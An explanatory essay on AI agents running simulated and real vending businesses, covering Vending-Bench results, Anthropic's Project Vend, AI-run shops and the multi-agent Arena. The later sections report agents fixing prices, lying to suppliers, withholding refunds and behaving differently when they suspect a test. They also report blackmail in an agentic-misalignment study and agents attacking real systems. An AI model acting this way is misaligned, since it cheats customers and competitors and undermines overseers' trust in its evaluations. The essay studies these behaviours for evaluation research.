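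The suppliers are simulated. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, the software looks up facts about the company, and GPT-4o writes the reply. Goods arrive a few days after the agent sends an order with a delivery address and an account number.

Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a base level of daily sales, and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. For example, a can of soda might cost the agent $1.00 and have a reference price of $2.00, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.00, the agent sells ten cans and makes a $10.00 profit. At $2.20, the price is 10% above the reference, so sales fall by 15% to an average of 8.5 cans, and the profit is $10.20. At $2.40, the agent sells seven cans and the profit is $9.80. The software also adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather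 and the variety of products, then adds random noise. The simulated customers cannot ask for discounts, lie or steal.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran the simulation five times with each model. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

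### What the models of 2025 did

The paper compares nine models with one person. These are some of the results:

| Operator | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
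| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked each product's daily sales and found that weekends were busier, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

Most failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. It read the expected delivery date in a supplier's email and told its assistant to fill the machine that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The assistant reported an error. A person would probably have checked again that afternoon, but the models rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, including a demand for payment within one second.

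The trigger is partly an artifact of the simulation, since a clearer delivery message might have prevented many of these collapses. The models' reaction is more informative, because real deliveries also arrive later than expected. Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the models failed because their memory filled up. The day a model's memory filled was only weakly correlated with the day its sales stopped (0.17), and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

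The scoring could also rank an agent that gave up in the first week above one that kept trading, which is not the order a shop owner would prefer. An agent that stops using its tools stops the clock, so it pays no more fees and keeps most of its $500. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days in four of its five runs but finished well above GPT-4o, which kept trading for longer and so paid more fees. GPT-4o sold more in its worst run (108 units) than Gemini 1.5 Flash did on average.

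### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder one, based partly on its experience with real vending machines. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and deliver another. Even honest suppliers bargain, deliveries run late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. Each agent runs its business for a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt, and is scored only on its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

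The leading scores before the model releases of November 2026 were:

| Model | Average final balance, five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± $1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 ± $787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± $1,346 |
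| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead is large compared with these margins, but the order of many neighboring models could easily change with another five runs. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy stock cheaply by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. The long breakdowns of 2025 therefore no longer determine which models lead.

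### Two human yardsticks

People cite two very different figures for human performance. The $844 in the first version came from one person who ran the machine for five hours through a chat window, with the same tools as the models and no previous knowledge of the task.

The comparison with o3-mini's $907 is slightly unfair to the human, whose run covered only 67 simulated days. The human gained about $5 a day, while an average o3-mini run lasted more than 100 days and gained less than $4 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about $14 a day.

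The other figure, $63,000, is an estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year of Vending-Bench 2, not a score that a person achieved. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, attributes the estimate to Andon Labs. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that amount.

Neither figure shows how well a competent shopkeeper would do. A beginner with five hours sets a low standard, while an estimate of strong play may set a very high one, especially if the people making it know how the simulated customers behave. For a fair comparison, several people would need to play the full year of Vending-Bench 2, starting with the same information as the models.

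A simple program would also be a useful baseline, as random bidders were for the double auction. It could reorder the same ten products whenever they ran low and always charge twice the wholesale price. The 2025 results include no such baseline.

### Why Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor

In May 2026, a new model scored far below the one it replaced. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran both at two settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives these final balances:

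| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's other capability tests, so the fall does not reflect a general loss of ability. More reasoning improved Opus 4.7's results but worsened Opus 4.8's, so comparing them only at Max effort would have exaggerated the difference.

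Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty for long periods and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

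Andon Labs suspects that memory loss explains the effect of the effort setting. When an agent's history grows too long, the software compacts it by replacing older text with a shorter version, which loses details. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max, so it went through more than twice as many compactions. A direct test would keep the effort at Max and let the history grow longer before each compaction.

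Anthropic's explanation is that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, then found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behavior. It removed the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest than Opus 4.7 but also easier to cheat and worse at negotiating.

These explanations are compatible, and they account for different parts of the table. The gap between the models shrinks from $7,945 at Max effort to $2,184 at High, because Opus 4.8 does better at High and Opus 4.7 does worse. Memory could explain why extra reasoning hurt Opus 4.8. The missing training fits Opus 4.8's trouble with scams and bargaining, and could explain why it trailed even at High. But the leaderboard's margins of error are often above $1,000, so the size of the gap at High is uncertain.

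The score therefore depends on bargaining skill, resistance to fraud, and how well a model's reasoning habits suit the way Andon Labs' harness handles memory. A company whose harness handles memory differently might see a much smaller drop.

A model's balance may also depend on its willingness to deceive. Andon Labs found earlier Claude models lying about refunds and fixing prices to raise their balance. Claude Opus 5 has since returned to Opus 4.7's level, but we can't tell from the balance alone whether it did so honestly.

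*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending operations, similarly argues that final results in general reveal little about why an agent succeeds. Some other recent business simulations measure separate abilities or identify which actions gained and lost money. For anyone choosing an agent, a record of how much it lost to fraud would be more useful than its place on a leaderboard.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

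By March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

This was a field test with real customers and goods, but some parts were simulated. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send real emails.

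The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run one. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free from a neighboring refrigerator.

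Customers could also easily talk the agent into bad business decisions. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. After someone jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other employees wanted one too. The agent bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

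For two days, the agent also behaved as if it were a person. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended after the agent wrote notes about an invented meeting with security that explained everything as an April Fools' joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

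### Procedures, tools and a lenient chief executive

The business improved considerably during the rest of 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by the end of the second phase, the business rarely lost money in any week. By then, the agent ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

Several things had changed at once. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers, browse suppliers' websites, set reminders, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also told it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes.

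A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Anthropic named it Seymour Cash and had it set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for leniency with customers and approved about eight times as many. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they had the same blind spots. An agent that designed custom clothing and gifts did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

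The agents' knowledge of the law was also patchy. One employee proposed a contract to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for delivery in January. Both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When another employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

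It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model, because the tools, the prompts and the customers' behavior had also changed. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

Anthropic therefore turned to people who had not yet lost interest, letting *Wall Street Journal* reporters run both the earlier and the later setup in their newsroom. Futurism reports that one agent ran a large vending kiosk with $1,000 to start, while another acted as chief executive. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was soon ruined. According to Saporiti, the journalists persuaded the agent to start a kind of socialist revolution and give its snacks away.

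The reporters were trying to break the system, so their trial is poor evidence of what ordinary office workers would do, but better evidence about security. The profits in Anthropic's office depended partly on how its customers chose to behave, and the later setup still could not cope with customers determined to exploit it.

### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs had also installed its own machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents made the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs for physical help. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store and a café.

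The store, Andon Market, is in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) adds that the agent set the prices and chose the products, including books about AI. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

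In August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent had forgotten its own attendance policy and that someone had to remind it before the dismissal. The employees have some protection from such decisions because, according to Fortune (2026), they work for Andon Labs itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal rights.

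The store was still losing money in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarizes an SFGATE report, describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful for sale. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the store except to advertise Andon Labs. If Andon Labs values the store partly for publicity, it may accept losses that an ordinary owner would not.

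In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, runs a café. Landymore (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona started with about $21,000. By May, after roughly four weeks, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup.

Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Day-to-day ordering went much worse. Mona sometimes bought too much bread and sometimes ordered it too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that weren't needed for anything on the menu.

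The café had still not made a profit in November 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Setup costs could explain the losses in May but not the small number of customers half a year later.

### Why the businesses are hard to compare

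The real businesses differed in almost every respect that could affect profit:

| Business | Model | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | Lost money |
| Anthropic's office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff in three cities | Few losing weeks by the end |
| *Wall Street Journal* kiosk | Claude | Reporters trying to exploit it | Ruined |
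| San Francisco store | Claude Sonnet 4.6, reportedly | The public | Losing money in September 2026 |
| Stockholm café | Google Gemini | The public | No profit by November 2026 |

The information about which model runs the store comes from a weak source, an automated news summary titled *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The prompts, tools and amount of human help also varied, so this is not a controlled comparison. It can't show that Claude is a better manager than Gemini or that selling is easier in an office than on a street.

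The results from these shops can't show that people would have done better. New shops often lose money, and no human manager has run the store or the café with the same budget and premises. A boutique with a long lease in an expensive neighborhood might fail under any manager. Publicity also makes sales harder to interpret. Andon Market advertises its appearance on the front page of *The New York Times*, which few new shops could match, and visitors who come to see an AI at work may not return.

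### What Vending-Bench predicted and what it missed

Vending-Bench appeared before any of these shops had reported results, so its similarities to them count as successful predictions. Its agents lost track of what they had ordered and what had arrived. In its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage. The gloves in Stockholm and the candles in San Francisco look like the same mistake. An agent in the simulation also responded to a small problem by contacting the authorities, as Claudius did when it emailed Anthropic's security team.

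Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the café's repeated orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. This is plausible but uncertain, because a full context window did not explain when agents failed in the original simulation. An agent can also repeat an order because it never recorded the first one or never checked its notes.

The simulation could not show how easily customers would manipulate the agents. A formula simulated its customers, who always paid the displayed price and so could not talk an agent into a discount. The most memorable failures in the simulation were hostile, such as Haiku's legal threats, while Claudius, which ran a real shop, was usually too obliging. Someone who had seen only the simulation might have worried about hostile agents instead of overly obliging ones.

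Employees and the law were also missing. The simulated assistant never arrives late or needs a schedule, and nothing in the original version tested whether a contract or a wage was legal. A vending machine is always open, so the agent never has to set opening hours. Andon Market's listed hours total 56 a week, but only six of them are on Saturday, when many people have time to shop. No version of Vending-Bench can help answer whether longer Saturday hours would bring in more customers.

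For the store and the café, the most important problem that Vending-Bench leaves out may be a shortage of customers. In the simulation, every product has a base level of sales, so an agent that stocks sensible goods at reasonable prices will find buyers. In Stockholm, customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days. An agent could therefore score well on Vending-Bench even if it couldn't attract people to a new business.

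Newer models earn more in Vending-Bench 2, and in Anthropic's shops Claudius made fewer losses with newer models and better tools. This suggests that progress in the simulation reflects something useful outside it, though the shop's customers and procedures also changed. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers and refund requests because real deployments showed that these matter, so its closer resemblance to a real shop is partly a later correction and doesn't count as a prediction in the way the forgotten orders do.

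Nobody has yet tested whether the leaderboard predicts which model would run a real shop better. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the first office shop, was not among the nine models in the original paper, and no two models have run the same shop under the same conditions. Anthropic's San Francisco office has two vending machines. A small but direct test would be to have two models with very different scores run one machine each, with the same tools, starting money and customers.

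## Cartels and lies in a simulated vending market

An agent in the standard version of Vending-Bench 2 has no competitors, so it cannot collude on prices. Andon Labs added competitors in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location for a simulated year. Agents there have formed cartels and double-crossed one another, and agents in Andon Labs' simulations have also lied to suppliers and withheld refunds. Their emails and reasoning leave little doubt about what they did, but it is much less clear whether they would do the same in a real shop. They may only have been following the prompt or playing what they took to be a game.

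### How the Arena works

Agents in the Arena can email one another, trade stock and transfer money. Andon Labs scores each agent individually, so cooperation helps an agent only if it raises that agent's own balance. The system prompt tells agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximize their bank balance after one year. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 games, the agents knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

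The simulated customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a price cut of one cent can take all of a rival's sales. Suppose three machines together sell 30 bottles of water a day, and each bottle costs the agents $1.50. If all three charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 a day. An agent that drops its price to $2.14 sells all 30 bottles and earns $19.20 a day until the others follow. The agents therefore have equally strong reasons to agree on a price and to break the agreement.

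No authority in the Arena punishes either choice. Agents can complain to "management", but management never intervened. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that every complaint drew the same automatic reply, which said the report "may or may not be acted upon".

One July game used almost exactly the prices in the example above. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15. After its rivals agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent an angry email but said it would not report Sol, because the trick was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify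 Opus 5.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was the first model to attract wide attention for this kind of conduct. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of its actions, which included colluding on prices, exploiting a desperate rival, and lying to suppliers about exclusivity. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the model agreed with one Arena rival to charge $3 for bottled water. When another rival ran out of KitKats, the model raised its own KitKat price by 75%. It also promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters".

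Andon Labs saw similar behavior from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, including using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It found no deception or power-seeking in runs of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, which also fixed prices less often than earlier models. But in one case, Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's price-fixing proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that broke an agreement.

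Some of the deception returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also invented a cheaper competing quote to bargain with a supplier. In another case, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices.

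Five games are too few to estimate rates reliably. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. The number of emails does not explain the whole difference, because emails about coordination were more than twice as common for Fable 5 after Andon Labs adjusted for total emails sent.

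In July, Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six. It recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products among the machines. It also invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts would be more informative alongside the number of truces each agent joined, because an agent that joins more truces has more chances to break one.

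Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games. In one game, it reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. If Sol's total also covers six games, it comes to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its average final balance.

Several news reports wrongly said that Opus 5 won. TechRepublic gives it a record average of $11,182 in a year of "competitive vending machine operation", and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also attributes that figure to the contest. The figure appears to be Opus 5's score when it ran a machine alone, since the single-agent leaderboard lists $11,181.87. TechFeed gives Arena balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The error makes ruthlessness look more profitable than it was. In the June games, Fable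 5 was the only agent to propose cartels, and it finished last.

### Fewer cartels, but more lies

In September, Andon Labs tested three newer models in four Arena games between them and six solo runs of each (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). None of the three colluded, but all of them lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, so it had the opportunity.

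Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, but it makes the reported ones hard to dismiss as errors.

In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts "for months". It had used that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The competing supplier then matched the false quote. The simulated suppliers apparently accepted such claims without checking them, while a real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or remember the customer.

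GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes.

| Model | Arena games | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | Never accepted | None found |
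| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | Accepted invitations | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | Proposed every cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | Proposed or joined in every game | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | Rejected about thirty times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4 | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 4 | None | Yes |

Opus 4.8 colluded but did not lie, while Opus 5.5 did the opposite, so a single score for "honesty" or "ruthlessness" would hide what a buyer needs to know. The Claude models stopped forming cartels between July and September, while the GPT models began to lie.

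### What the prompt contributed

People commonly defend the agents by saying that they did what the prompt told them to. TechRadar, for example, attributes Opus 4.6's success to taking its instructions as literally as possible. An employee whose manager said "do whatever it takes", and who saw that nobody acted on complaints, might also conclude that the company did not care about the rules.

The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because in the June games one model proposed cartels, another joined them and the third refused, all under the same prompt. These differences must come from the models, or from how each reacted to the others. Training probably contributed, as it did to Opus 4.7's dishonesty.

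The instruction did not remove every limit, either. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. Alternatively, the model's training may have covered insurance fraud more directly than conversations about price. One refusal is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

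Still, how often the misconduct occurred may depend largely on the prompt. A direct test would run the same games without the phrase "do whatever it takes", and again with an added sentence that forbids false statements and agreements with competitors. TechRepublic cites a related result from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI agents manage other agents. A clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. A company could give its own agent a similar instruction, so the rate of cartels under "do whatever it takes" is a poor estimate of the rate under a careful prompt. It is a better guide to what might happen if the prompt mentions only profit.

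Although the Arena had no penalties, Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it suspected that the simulation would punish it. It seldom gave ethical reasons, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more". An agent that behaves well only out of fear may behave better in a shop with an active regulator than it did in the Arena, and worse wherever it thinks no one is checking. List's card dealers in the field similarly behaved worse when buyers could not verify the quality of a ticket.

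### Agents that think nobody is real

Another defense is that the agents knew they were in a simulation and treated it as a game, much as people bluff at poker without being dishonest in the rest of their lives. The agents' reasoning does show simulation awareness, an agent's belief that its surroundings are simulated. While deciding whether to pay a customer, Fable 5 wrote that it could skip the payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

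By November, a model could recognize the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, running a machine alone, recalled the customer formula from the original Vending-Bench paper. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took a customer's complaint for a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It finished twelfth, though nobody has shown that its suspicion caused the poor result.

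Some of the agents' excuses could also be made in a real market. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 reasoned that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", because the rules permitted messages and did not list price agreements as an offense. An agent in a real company could make the same argument if its prompt contained nothing about competition law. Early in one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same game, it considered offering a rival a price agreement that it could present as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It would have had little need for a cover story if it had seen the agreement as an innocent move in a game.

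Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provides evidence against the idea that the agents misbehaved because they thought nobody was real. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company, where it read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures in AI agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

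An important weakness of the blackmail comparison is that the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, so the runs in which the model suspected a test may have differed in other ways. For instance, the model might have reasoned more carefully in those runs, making it less likely to blackmail anyone regardless of what it believed.

A model's behavior probably also depends on what it takes the test to measure. An executive's affair and an imminent shutdown look like a test of ethics, so a model that suspects a test has reason to behave well. Because a vending contest scored on money looks like a test of profit, the same suspicion might reduce blackmail but increase price-fixing. That would reconcile the blackmail result with the excuses in the Arena, but no published experiment has tested it directly.

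During a July 2026 test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). It told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, instead of waiting to see what the model believed. The attack rate did not fall. When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

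This is stronger evidence against the game defense than the blackmail comparison is, because the institute controlled the change. The model could still have disbelieved what it was told, and hacking tests differ from vending contests. But the result suggests that telling an agent its victims are real may not restrain it, even if it can recognize the harm when asked. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may overstate how much safer they would be in ordinary use.

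An agent can also be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that everything was simulated, but someone had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the conduct misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

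An agent's knowledge that it was in a simulation is therefore little reassurance to a company. If the agent misbehaves because it believes its customers are simulated, it is safe only while it can tell them from real ones. Real shops give it plenty of reasons to doubt that they are real. In Anthropic's office shop, Claudius received requests that sound like test questions, such as the proposed onion contract. Vending-Bench 2 also includes events that happen in real shops, such as suppliers closing and customers demanding refunds.

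### Strengthening the hint on purpose

Psychologists and economists have long worried that people in an experiment guess what the experimenter wants and try to provide it. They call the resulting change in behavior a demand effect. It is narrower than the effect of scrutiny on List's dealers, because people can behave differently when watched without having any idea what the observer hopes to find.

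*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), by Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth, proposes a way to measure demand effects. Experimenters usually try to hide what they expect, but in this method they tell one group that they expect high responses and another that they expect low ones. The average response without any demand effect should lie between the two groups' averages.

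This assumes that people don't move away from the hint, and that the deliberate hint is at least as strong as whatever they would have guessed on their own. A narrow range then means that demand effects can't have distorted the result much, while a wide range means only that they could have.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested how people respond to hints about what researchers want, using 11 standard tasks, including the dictator game, and about 19,000 participants. With the mild hint, participants were told that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. On average, responses to the upward and downward versions differed by only 0.13 standard deviations. The gap grew to about 0.6 standard deviations when participants were told they would be doing the researchers a favor. This suggests that people would comply when asked outright,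 but that their own vague guesses about what researchers wanted probably had only a modest effect on most results.

The method can also test whether a difference between two groups is robust. Suppose one model joins cartels in 55% of Arena games when the prompt says the testers expect agents to coordinate prices, and in 30% when it says they expect agents to set prices independently. Suppose another model's rates with the same two hints are 20% and 5%. The first model then colludes more by at least 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points and at most 55 − 5 = 50. A tester could defend the claim that it colludes more, but not a precise figure for the gap.

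A test of AI agents would need to vary separately what the agents believe the testers hope to see and whether they believe anyone can get hurt. One line in the prompt could say that the testers expect many cartels, or few. A second could say that the other machines belong to real shopkeepers and the customers are members of the public, or that software plays everyone. Either line could also be left out, which makes nine possible prompts. If the agents form cartels because they think they are playing a harmless game, cartels should become rarer whenever the prompt says that the people are real, regardless of what the testers say they expect. If the agents are trying to please the testers, the number of cartels should follow the stated expectations.

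A small experiment from November 2026, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), resembles one part of this design. Models were given a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and some prompts began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The size of a demand effect can therefore differ greatly between consecutive versions of a model.

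The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It also used the line that had looked most revealing in earlier work, so the effect may shrink when someone repeats the test. The experiment included no opposite line saying that the work was real, so the 7% is the lower end of a range with no known upper end. Other results give some reason to suspect that the upper end is high. Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. It was unusually well behaved mainly in environments that it could recognize as traps.

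Anthropic measures how often test awareness influences its models but has published much less about the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, for which investigators looked at the model's internal activity and its written reasoning. They linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Upward and downward hints would show both.

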